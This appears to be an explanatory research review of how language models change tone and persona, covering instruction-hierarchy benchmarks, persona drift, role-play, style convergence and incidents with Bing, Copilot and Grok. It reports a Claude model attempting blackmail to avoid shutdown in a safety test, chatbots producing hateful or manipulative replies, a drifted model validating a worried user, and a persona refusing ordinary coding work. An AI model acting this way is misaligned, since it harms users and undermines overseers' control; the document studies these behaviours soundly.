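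Of ten models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7% of tasks correct. GPT-5.4 got 39.5%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, but those tests included a different kind of task, protecting the system prompt from users who try to extract it.

The scores are low partly because breaking one instruction fails the whole task. In the programming tasks, the model had to follow an average of six code-style rules that prevailed over conflicting ones, and GPT-5.4 followed all of them 67.9% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would have followed each rule about 94% of the time, because 0.94⁶ is about 0.69. A user who makes a single request about tone would see far fewer failures than these scores suggest.

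Conflicts do make the tasks harder. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of levels from 6 (no conflicts) to 12 (up to 11 conflicts) while keeping the number of winning rules fixed, the models' accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points. The harder prompts also contained more instructions in total, so some of the fall may come from the extra text.

The choice of numbers affected the results more than it should have. When larger numbers took precedence instead of smaller ones, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Another test changed the values slightly but kept their order, and 16.4% of GPT-5.4's programming tasks switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these switches, but the change in average accuracy from one format to the other is harder to explain that way.

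### Teaching a model to reason about rank

Developers have tried several ways of training models to prioritize some instructions over others. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues (2024) wrote training examples in which the model should follow the more privileged instruction. Wu and colleagues (2025) marked each instruction's role in the model's input encoding. Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about which conflicting instruction has priority before they answer.

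The model may learn a shortcut instead of the principle. According to Balp-Straffon and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of training often teaches superficial cues rather than a real separation of roles. For instance, a model could learn to favour whatever comes at the start of the context, which fails when a developer's rule appears elsewhere. In an earlier version of their paper, Geng and colleagues (2025) also report that fine-tuning and better prompts brought only modest improvements.

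Enough reasoning seems to help. On ManyIH-Bench's programming tasks, GPT-5.4's score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 27.9% with reasoning off to 18.7% at low effort, then rose to 51.3% at high effort. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude worked through the conflicts in its visible answer when reasoning was off, but at low effort it stopped doing so and didn't do enough hidden reasoning to compensate.

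More reasoning doesn't guarantee a better score, since the model that wrote the longest reasoning ranked only seventh on these tasks. But GPT-5.4's score rose enough to suggest that part of the problem is working out whose instruction prevails, which a model can do better with time to think. It is unknown whether this carries over to tone. A rule about indentation is either followed or broken, but a model can conclude that the developer wants formality and still write something chatty.

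### Revoking one's own rule

When the same person gives both instructions, the model can't rank them by authority, so it has to decide whether the later one is a revision, an exception or a mistake.

In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues studied contradictions that users write by accident. They gave each of 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts six kinds of requirements, including style, then added requirements that contradicted them. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, strong models usually recognised conflicts of style. On a score that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.1, GPT-4o 89.8, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 88.5 and Llama 3.1 8B 66.7. Random guessing would score 50.

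Without such a question, the models seldom mentioned the conflicts. When a request contained one or two, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them most often. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in another 9% it pointed out the conflict and resolved it itself. With five or six conflicts, it asked for clarification 83% of the time.

He and colleagues regard silence about a conflict as a fault, because users may not notice that the model has ignored half of what they wanted. When they told models to check for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked in 96% of requests with a conflict, up from 1%, but also in 40% of requests without one. Silence is usually right when a user openly revokes a rule. A user who has just written "forget the formal rule" knows that it contradicts the earlier request, and would find a question about it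 tiresome. Asking is useful when a user requests a formal letter, later writes "make it fun", and could mean either a lighter letter or a different register altogether.

The study also tested the effect of order by putting the added requirement before or after the original one in conflicts of content, keywords and phrases. GPT-4o's results were as follows.

| Order | Original requirement met | Added requirement met |
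|---|---|---|
| Original first, added later | 44% | 43% |
| Added first, original later | 65% | 24% |

GPT-4o met the original requirements 87% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When two requirements conflicted, it met the later one 54% of the time and the earlier one 34%, averaged across the two rows. Coming last therefore helps a requirement but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Even when the original requirement came first, GPT-4o met it about as often as the conflicting one, perhaps because the original fitted more naturally into the rest of the request.

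All of these requirements were in a single message, and the tests of order did not include style requirements. In none of the benchmarks discussed here does a user set a rule, let the model follow it for a while and then cancel it. *IHEval* comes closest, but it measures whether the model keeps following the system's rule, not whether a user's change takes effect.

A direct test would be easy to build. It should avoid formality, because a model that ignored "forget the formal rule" and a model that returned to its default would both sound formal. Pirate speech is better. The experimenter could measure how often a model talks like a pirate while the rule applies (P_rule), after the user cancels it (P_cancel) and in a chat that never had the rule (P_none). The share of the rule's effect that the cancellation removes is then

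(P_rule − P_cancel) / (P_rule − P_none)

With invented values of 0.96, 0.25 and 0.02, the result is (0.96 − 0.25)/(0.96 − 0.02), or about 76%. To find out why some pirate speech remains, the experimenter could replace the earlier pirate replies with plain ones. If the pirate speech then disappears, the cancellation had worked but the model was still copying its earlier replies. If it continues, the old rule still has some effect.

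Some models are likely to keep writing formally after a user cancels a rule requiring it, because the rule and the replies that followed it remain in the context. A user who wants slang should therefore ask for it instead of only cancelling the formal rule.

### Obedience, recency or a reading of intent

A model may follow the user's latest request for several reasons. It may have learned a rule that later instructions replace earlier ones. It may give more weight to recent text, regardless of its content. Or it may infer what the user now wants. When a user simply drops an earlier rule, all three lead to the same reply, so we can't tell from the reply which one produced it.

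There is some evidence that models favour the most recent text. Kossen and colleagues, for example, found a lean towards the latest labels. In He and colleagues' test, the two requirements arrived in the same message, so the user had no time to change their mind. But a person might also read a contradictory last line as a correction, so the result is compatible with a sensible reading of the user's intent.

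A preference for later text can't fully explain how models resolve conflicts between a developer and a user. It would favour the user, whose message comes after the system prompt. But in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' control, the same requirement also came first, and Llama-3.1-8B followed it more often when it was outside the system prompt. Something other than order must have made the model less likely to follow the system prompt, such as the prompt's distance from the task or a learned tendency to attend to what the user asks.

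The accounts predict different behaviour when the latest instruction isn't the user's own. For example, a user might ask for formal answers, then paste in an email that ends "please keep it casual" and ask for a summary. A model that merely favours recent text would become casual. One that follows OpenAI's rules would stay formal because those rules give quoted text no authority, and one that infers the user's intent would also stay formal.

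A simple rule of following the latest instruction can also conflict with what the user intends. A language learner might write, "Answer only in formal English for the next ten messages, even if I complain", and three messages later write, "ugh, can we stop this". Under that rule, the model should stop. But the learner asked in advance for such complaints to be ignored, so a good tutor would probably carry on, or ask whether the learner is serious.

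OpenAI's own rules allow this, because the model is meant to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. The rules also make the outcome harder to predict. If the latest message always prevailed, users would know exactly what "forget the formal rule" would do, but the result would sometimes defeat what they had planned. It seems reasonable to let the model guess about tone, since the user can correct a wrong guess with one more message. For an instruction such as "don't send anything until I've checked it", a casual later remark should have to be much clearer before the model treats it as permission.

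## Changes of frame: fiction, emotional talk and questions about the model itself

A user can change how a model writes without giving it an example or an instruction about style. If a conversation starts to read like a short story, the most likely next reply will also read like part of a short story. No rule forbids this change and nobody has revoked an earlier rule, so there is no conflict to resolve with the instruction hierarchy.

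### One question in three frames

Suppose three users ask, in exactly the same words, "Can deleted photos be recovered?"

- In a support ticket, the question comes after the phone's model, the date of the deletion and the number of missing files. The likely reply is a numbered list that starts with the recently deleted folder and the cloud backup.
- In a story that the user wants continued, a woman puts the question to an old repairman at closing time. The likely reply is the repairman's, perhaps a shrug and a remark about people who never make copies. It may contain no usable advice.
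- In a message sent at three in the morning, the user adds that these were the last photos of their father and that they haven't told their sister. The likely reply opens with sympathy, in short sentences, and reaches the backup later.

The story changes who is speaking, so in the persona selection model's sum over characters, it raises P(character | context) for the repairman. The confession mostly changes the register, since the same Assistant can give the same advice more gently, so it mainly affects P(reply | character, context) for the Assistant.

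Problems smaller than a bereavement can also bring out the gentler register. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the Assistant and its personas, includes a prompt from a user who is "drowning in decisions" and can't pick a yoga mat. The model's reply began "Okay, okay, breathe" and invited the user to take a deep breath "with me" before it discussed mats.

If such messages continue, the speaker may change too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the speaker is a close confidant rather than the Assistant start at 1 to 99, and that each intimate message is five times as likely in a conversation with a confidant. The probability that the speaker is a confidant is then about 5% after one message, 20% after two and 56% after three. A practical question that is five times as likely in a conversation with the Assistant would lower it to 20% again. On this account, the whole conversation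 influences the next reply, not just the latest message.

### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues tested this with their Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that separates default replies from role-play. Three open models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, each talked with users simulated by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Combining five user backgrounds with 20 topics gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt, so they had no instruction to leave the default persona.

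The replies moved slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted towards the role-play end and ended much further from the default. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

The team then grouped the users' messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the replies nearest to and furthest from the Assistant.

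| Messages followed by drift | Messages that kept the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own processes | Bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist |
| Demanding a description of what it experiences | Technical questions |
| Asking for a particular author's voice | Editing and refinement |
| Disclosing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

Two of these groups come from writing help. One user's request for a "rougher, more ironic" text moved the model away from the default, while another's request for fewer buzzwords kept it there. The domain therefore matters less than whether the request makes the model speak as someone else.

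Lu and colleagues also used the meaning of the latest user message to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. These predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but a prediction of the change from the previous reply accounted for only 10% (R² of 0.10). They conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

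This seems to count against the gradual accumulation in the invented example, but the test can't settle the matter, because the latest message in a conversation resembles the earlier ones and so carries information about them. If the prediction depends partly on telling therapy from coding, a single message is enough to do that. The low figure for change is also unsurprising, because similar messages in a row should produce replies in similar places, and the remaining differences are largely noise. A better test would insert the same technical question into a therapy-like conversation and a coding session, then compare the replies.

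One of the team's case studies comes close to this. Qwen, playing a criminal, moved further from the Assistant when the user asked about its background and back towards it when the user asked for explanations. It returned only after several such questions, which suggests that the earlier conversation also had some influence.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. A person read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but a model told to play a troubled user may stay on its subject more persistently than a real user would. The result for coding is also limited, since Ding and colleagues found drift in much longer sessions.

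Nobody has established why questions about the model itself have such a strong effect. A researcher who spoke to Understanding AI pointed out that developers train some assistants to deny having preferences or internal states, even though the models seem to have implicit preferences. This tension could make it easier for a model to switch to a character that claims to be conscious. If so, assistants whose developers let them discuss their preferences openly should drift less, which researchers could test.

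Drift can affect what a model says as well as its tone. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen hedged carefully at first, but when the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen a role and a harmless question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the Assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. These correlations account for only 15% to 27% of the variation, so most of it had other sources, including which role the model was playing.

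### Bing in February 2023

An early public case was the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 before that model was public, as Microsoft (2023) later confirmed. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife, according to Understanding AI. Roose wrote that the conversation disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards, GeekWire reported.

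Microsoft had published a review of the chatbot's first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, the night before Roose's column appeared. It acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. It added that such replies took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see them.

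*You've never talked to a language model* (2023), an essay from the same week, makes the point about tone more generally. It argues that a language model does not keep track of which participant in the conversation it is, much as a chess engine would keep playing if someone turned the board round in the middle of a game. On this view, a user who writes like a journalist coaxing secrets out of a machine will tend to get replies that sound like a machine with secrets.

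Later evidence supports the explanation based on tone more than the one based on length. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations could last as long as the therapy-like ones, up to 15 turns, but stayed near the default. In 2024, a single message could change the persona of Copilot, Microsoft's later chatbot. Understanding AI describes how a user, without asking Copilot to play a role, complained about its supposed new name, SupremacyAGI, and about a supposed duty to worship it. The chatbot often answered as a master demanding obedience. Microsoft patched the problem within days.

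Length may still contribute, because a long session gives the user time to establish a frame and adds the model's own odd replies to the context. Microsoft's reassurance that drift takes a lot of prompting looks weaker, because the users in the therapy-like conversations were describing their troubles and weren't trying to provoke anything. But the comparison with Bing is an analogy, because Lu and colleagues studied smaller, open models and nobody has published a similar analysis of the 2023 chatbot.

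### What an assigned role changes

A line such as "You are a senior software engineer" sets a frame explicitly. It can change how the model describes itself, which requests it complies with and how well it performs, and studies find quite different effects on each.

The identity a model states depends on the kind of role it is given. A model given an ordinary job usually still identifies itself as a language model, as Lu and colleagues' economist did. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B detailed system prompts for 15 historical characters, covering each one's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. The model then answered every question about its identity in character, but its outlook changed only in part. Its answers to broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 59 out of 100 for fit with the character, compared with about 5 without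 a persona.

Some models refuse to answer as an assigned persona, or answer as an AI assistant instead. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) measured how often this happened with prompts that assign a demographic identity. Three of the models did it in at most 2.4% of cases. Gemma 3 27B did it far more often for some combinations of prompt and demographic group, and an interview format generally made it more common. The researchers suspect that the instruction to simulate a person conflicted with a system prompt telling the model to act as an AI assistant.

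A model can also announce a role that adds little to its answer. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) includes a condition in which the prompt named an occupation and the researchers also steered the model's activations towards it. Llama 3.1 8B explicitly named its occupation in 24% of answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B in less than 1%. Llama did so about twice as often when the question was outside the occupation's field as when it was inside (27% against 13%). This may be because a model playing a nurse can show the role in an answer about tax only by mentioning it.

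Giving a model a role can change which tasks it will do, even if the prompt doesn't mention behaviour. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested two models on the same programming tasks, varying only the persona in the system prompt. When the prompt described a research librarian, one model hedged and refused to write code, but the other did not. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance but noticed this effect only when they read the outputs, so it needs a separate test.

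Evidence that a role improves accuracy is weak. The same study had little room to show improvement, because both models already scored between about 0.92 and 0.97 without a special persona. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues whose title reports that personas in system prompts do not improve performance. Asking a model to act as an expert therefore seems more likely to give it an expert's manner than to make it more accurate. A role could still lower performance, for example if a model playing a librarian refuses to write code.

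Judgement is easier to change than skill, as the task choices of Gilg and colleagues' "evil" persona showed.

### Writing a story and having a part in it

A model can write fiction without speaking as a character. For example, it can write about a ghost without claiming to be one. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares stories with conversations in which the model itself plays a part.

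They trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. Such a classifier might only detect which answer the conversation calls for. The team therefore included training examples from a chat in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers on purpose. They then computed

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

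where φ is the classifier's score and the sum covers all the questions. A positive margin means that factual answers look more factual to the classifier, and a negative one means that the two have swapped places.

The team put two existing conversations into the model's context as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's accuracy on these questions changed in a similar way.

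| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

For the questions about consciousness, the researchers counted denials of subjective experience as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. That objection applies less to the chakra questions.

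The margin changed in a similar way when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself. It barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations did. The subject of the fiction seems to matter less than whether the model has been speaking as someone in it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that requests to write in a particular voice cause drift, while requests for editing do not.

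Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and the questions themselves may have influenced which role the model played. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so more capable models may be more susceptible.

### Performing a role or becoming someone else

When a model speaks as Darwin or as a conscious machine, it may be performing. If so, it still represents its lines as false, and that representation still affects what it does. Or the character may have become the model's working persona, which determines what the model treats as true and worth doing. Neither description requires the model to be aware of anything.

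Sturgeon and colleagues tested for the difference by having a character assert a false belief of its time, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B stood by false claims and reasoned from them after three kinds of fine-tuning.

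| Fine-tuning | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller course of character training | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers other kinds of falsehood, including denials of historical atrocities. Characters that came only from a prompt or from examples stood by their false beliefs even less often than those in the first row. The model in the first row stood by true claims 65% of the time, so it was not simply in the habit of giving way. It also often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

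This is good evidence that a model prompted to be Darwin is playing a role. The fuller training produced something closer to a new working persona, and the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after it than before. The comparison also shows that fluent role-play is a poor guide to how deeply a model has adopted a persona, since the lightly trained model gave its name and history in character 98% of the time.

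Lampinen and colleagues also favour the role-play interpretation. They gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the classifier's readings changed back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A lasting change of belief would not reverse at every turn. But the result is also a problem for the idea of a performer, because if the representation of what is factual changes with the part the model is playing, it can't also be the performer's private opinion.

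The two studies seem to disagree, since prompting Llama to play Darwin left its representation of truth nearly unchanged, while a conversation reversed Gemma's on some subjects. But the studies used different models, classifiers and claims. Physicists settled the question of the aether long ago, and the training data probably includes many texts about it, whereas texts about machine consciousness conflict. Gemma's context also included several turns of argument for the claims, while Llama's only described a character. To find out which difference matters, researchers could prompt a model to play Darwin and defend the aether for ten turns, apply both classifiers, and then challenge its claims.

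Philosophers disagree about whether there is a performer. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, consider two people playing Dungeons and Dragons as a queen and a bard. One could explain the game by attributing minds to the queen and the bard as well as the players, but attributing minds only to the players explains it more simply and reliably. The queen and the bard therefore have no minds. Keeling and Street think the characters in a chat with a language model are different. These characters emerge from the exchange between user and model, and if attributing beliefs and desires to them is the best way to predict the conversation, they plausibly have minds.

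Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting character a user seems to talk to is an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive replies. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the user is talking to a "quasi-agent" that belongs to the conversation thread rather than to any particular hardware.

Keeling and Street's criterion can be applied to the experiments, although they don't do this themselves. A Victorian would have little reason to give up the aether because of one vague objection, so something other than the character helps to predict the retraction, and positing a player behind the character is of some use. In the conversation about chakras, Gemma got every question on the subject wrong, and the character alone predicts those answers well.

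The distinction is useful in safety testing. Understanding AI describes a test in which a Claude model read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive who was having an affair would shut it down that afternoon. In some runs, it attempted blackmail. The company's entire email system held 11 messages, and when asked, Claude Opus said 65% of the time that it thought it was in an evaluation. Sharan Maiya, who researches character training, is not surprised when a model does something bad if the story is clearly building up to it.

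If the model blackmailed the executive because the scenario read like a story, the test is weak evidence of how it would act in an ordinary office. An experimenter could check this by keeping the threat of shutdown and the compromising fact but burying both among thousands of dull messages. If the model still found and connected the two facts but blackmailed much less often, that would suggest it had been completing a story. If the rate stayed the same, the behaviour could still harm a real executive, even if it was role-play.

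## Adopting the other speaker's style without being asked

A model may reply more casually to a user who types "hey can u fix this real quick" than to one who writes a carefully punctuated request, even if the user gives it no example, rule or story to follow. People also pick up a conversation partner's sentence length, choice of nouns and even use of small words such as "the" and "but", mostly without noticing. Linguists call this linguistic convergence.

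### Scoring a match

A common score compares how much of a feature two consecutive turns contain:

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the amount of the feature in the message and b is the amount in the reply. If the feature is length, a 10-word message and a 30-word reply score 1 − 20/40 = 0.50. A 12-word reply to the same message scores 1 − 2/22, or about 0.91. Swapping the two turns doesn't change the score, so it can't show which speaker adapted to the other.

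A high similarity score doesn't prove that one speaker adapted to the other. Most turns in casual conversation are short, so even unrelated turns often have similar lengths. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, scored a collection of everyday dialogues in this way. Real replies averaged 0.69 on length, and random replies from other conversations averaged 0.66. Only the 0.03 difference can count as evidence of convergence.

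### Sixteen models in other people's conversations

Blevins and colleagues tested eight base models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. The conversations were everyday dialogues written by learners of English, scenes from film scripts, and radio interviews. Each model read the first five turns of a conversation, then wrote the sixth and the rest of that speaker's turns in place of the human. The team compared each reply with the turn just before it. The two baselines were the human speaker's original reply and a random turn from the same collection.

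Besides length, the team measured function words (such as pronouns, articles and negations), repeated proper nouns, and "token novelty", the share of words in the reply that did not appear in the previous turn. A lower token novelty score means that the model reused more of the other speaker's words. The paper's formula instead gives the share of repeated words, but the results fit the verbal definition, because random replies score higher than real ones.

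Pairing each of sixteen models with each of three collections gives 48 settings. The models matched length significantly more closely than the human speakers did in 62.5% of these settings, and reused significantly more words in 79.2%.

The length result is the less secure of the two. In the paper's tables, each model's length score for the film scripts matches its score for the radio interviews to five decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. In the everyday dialogues, only four of the sixteen models scored above the human speakers. The team also cut the models' replies off at 40 tokens, whereas turns in the interviews averaged 48 words. A guest who answers a short question at length gets a low matching score, and the cutoff prevented the models from giving such long answers.

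The result for reused words is stronger but depends on training. In the radio interviews, all eight base models reused more words than the human speakers, while only one of the eight post-trained models did. Post-trained models generally converged less on the other measures too. Larger models also tended to converge less, but that trend was not statistically significant.

Proper nouns were the main exception. In the everyday dialogues, the post-trained Gemma 27B had a proper-noun overlap of 6.7% with the previous turn, compared with 2.0% for its base version and 1.5% for the human speakers. Post-trained models seem especially likely to repeat a name that the other speaker has just mentioned.

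The function-word scores are harder to interpret. A reply without quantifiers, such as "some" or "many", counts as matching a message that has none. The largest base Llama model rarely used quantifiers regardless of what the other speaker wrote, so it matched many messages without adapting to them. By contrast, post-trained Gemma 27B used conjunctions so often that it scored as less convergent than a person.

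The task also differs from an ordinary chat because models were prompted to continue a conversation between two people, not to answer as an assistant. A model that continues a film scene should sound like the film. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier turns of the speaker it was continuing more than the partner's, as human replies do. Some of the match therefore comes from the model staying in character.

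### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in eight languages. This study used a measure that has a direction:

convergence of B towards A = P(B's reply has the feature, given that A's message has it) − P(B's reply has the feature)

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot uses a negation in 50% of all its replies but in 70% of its replies to messages that contain one. Its convergence on negation is the difference, 0.20. The same calculation with the roles reversed measures how far users follow the chatbot. The table gives the results for English, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison.

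| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted its use of function words to its users about twice as much as they adapted theirs to it, and its use of nouns three times as much. It adapted more than its users did in all eight languages. Blevins reports that Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in English conversations with GPT-4o.

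Some of ChatGPT's convergence on nouns is unavoidable, because an answer about a printer has to mention the printer. Blevins tried to limit this by choosing nouns that have a synonym, but the user's word is often still the natural one. Message length may also inflate the scores, since a long message is more likely to contain any given kind of word and may get a longer reply.

People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other, but *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants. A chatbot that matches its users' style may therefore end up less formal than a human agent doing the same job.

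### Emotion, slang and dialect

Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or partners, partly match their users' emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) paired users' messages with the chatbots' next replies and estimated how strongly each emotion in the reply followed the same emotion in the message. The slopes were between 0.089 and 0.333. At the top of that range, a message that scores 0.3 higher on an emotion gets a reply that scores about 0.1 higher.

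These replies also show patterns other than matching. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users talk to Replika, a companion app. The users' messages were most often neutral or approving, but the most frequent emotion in Replika's replies was curiosity. The researchers interpret this as a way to keep the user talking. A friend who asks a lot of questions also keeps a conversation going, so the pattern alone doesn't show what the company intended.

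Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, sometimes copies a user's slang. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million posts from conversations with Grok between March and October 2025. A program flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, about 0.09%, and the researchers read all of them. Many followed a request to play a character. Others copied the tone of a user who had sworn at Grok or used aggressive slang. In one case, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then insulted the chatbot. Grok replied in profane slang but still gave a scientific explanation, which was that heat changes the muscle proteins.

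The team read only the flagged replies, so the study can't show how often a rude message gets a rude answer or how often Grok ignored a hostile tone.

There is less evidence about dialect. *Finding A Voice* (2025) describes a chatbot that uses African American English, but its designers had a language model translate each standard English reply into the dialect. This shows that a model can write the dialect on request, but not that it will switch to the dialect just because a user writes in it.

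### When the system prompt sets a style

A developer can specify a style in the system prompt, but this doesn't necessarily stop the model from matching the other speaker's. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) gave two copies of a model different styles, such as "poetic and evocative" or "straightforward, and no-nonsense", and let them talk. They found that the copies' sentence structures still adapted to each other. None of the prompts told the model to ignore its partner's style, though, so a more explicit instruction might work better.

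In an informal 2026 experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro handled such a conflict in different ways. In one conversation, the system prompt told the model that it was a cheerful helper for young children, but the user wrote about investment risk and a drop in household income during maternity leave. In its written reasoning, the model noted that these were adult subjects but decided to explain them in children's terms. In another conversation, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist. The model noticed that the messages didn't fit this description and changed its manner. The experiment shows that both outcomes occur, but not how often, because only seven conversations with this model finished and some of the simulated users asked outright for a different level of detail.

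Developers can also allow limited style matching. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) studied a companion chatbot called Kagami in conversations with 162 people. In one version, the system prompt told it to keep its own friendly style. In the other, a program measured the style of each user message and rewrote the prompt to match, for example by adding "Adopt a casual, relaxed tone."

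Brandt then used the recorded messages to test gentler rules. One of them blends the user's style with the chatbot's previous style:

new style = (1 − α) × previous style + α × user's style

Suppose 0 is very formal, 10 is very casual, and α is 0.25, so the chatbot closes a quarter of the gap each turn. If the chatbot is at 2 and the user jumps to 10, the chatbot moves to 4, and then to 5.5 if the user stays at 10. A second rule caps the size of each step. The program's target style switched between formal, neutral and informal in 25.4% of turns with full matching, compared with 9.2% with blending and a cap.

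Those figures describe the program's targets, not actual replies. When GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies, the limits also made their style steadier, but by much less than in the calculation. In Brandt's illustration, a user writes one formal sentence and then "lol ok nvm. u good?" The chatbot that fully matches the user's style replies "yo im good! just chillin", while the reply from the chatbot with limits includes a brief laugh and says in ordinary English that it is doing well.

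### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). X deleted some of the posts within hours. Grok also attacked a woman it called Cindy Steinberg. According to CBS News, users pointed out that it had identified the wrong person, and Grok admitted this several times but then continued, sometimes in the same conversation. xAI froze Grok's account that evening, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The posts were public, so these facts don't depend on xAI's version of events.

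Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another instructed it to reply like a human and be engaging. The third read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

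If this is right, the developer had asked for matching, even though the users had not. The company says it identified the lines through ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. That is the right kind of test, but the statement includes no figures from it.

The three lines may not be the whole explanation. xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. However, Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reported that on the day of the apology, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model. Both statements could be true if the instructions brought out something the model had already learned, but then the instructions were only part of the cause. The historian Angus Johnston also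 rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

The instruction to reflect a post's tone can explain why Grok wrote hateful replies in threads that were already hateful, but it can't easily explain hateful replies in other threads. Researchers with access to the system could test this by running both kinds of thread with every combination of the three lines, which gives 2 × 2³ = 16 conditions. If Grok wrote hateful replies in ordinary threads even without the line about tone, something else must have contributed.

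The posts collected by Migliarini and colleagues can't settle the matter. They include posts from July 2025, when Grok made antisemitic remarks, but the team's program found no identity attacks in any of Grok's replies. Probably the collection lacks the deleted posts, or the program failed to recognise them as attacks.

### Three explanations

Blevins and colleagues suspect that models match the other speaker's style because they learned to predict text. Base models train on complete documents, often by a single author. The style tends to stay the same throughout, so continuing in the style of the preceding text is usually a good prediction. Models copy sample answers in much the same way, but here they copy the other speaker's text. Base models generally converge more than post-trained ones, which supports this explanation.
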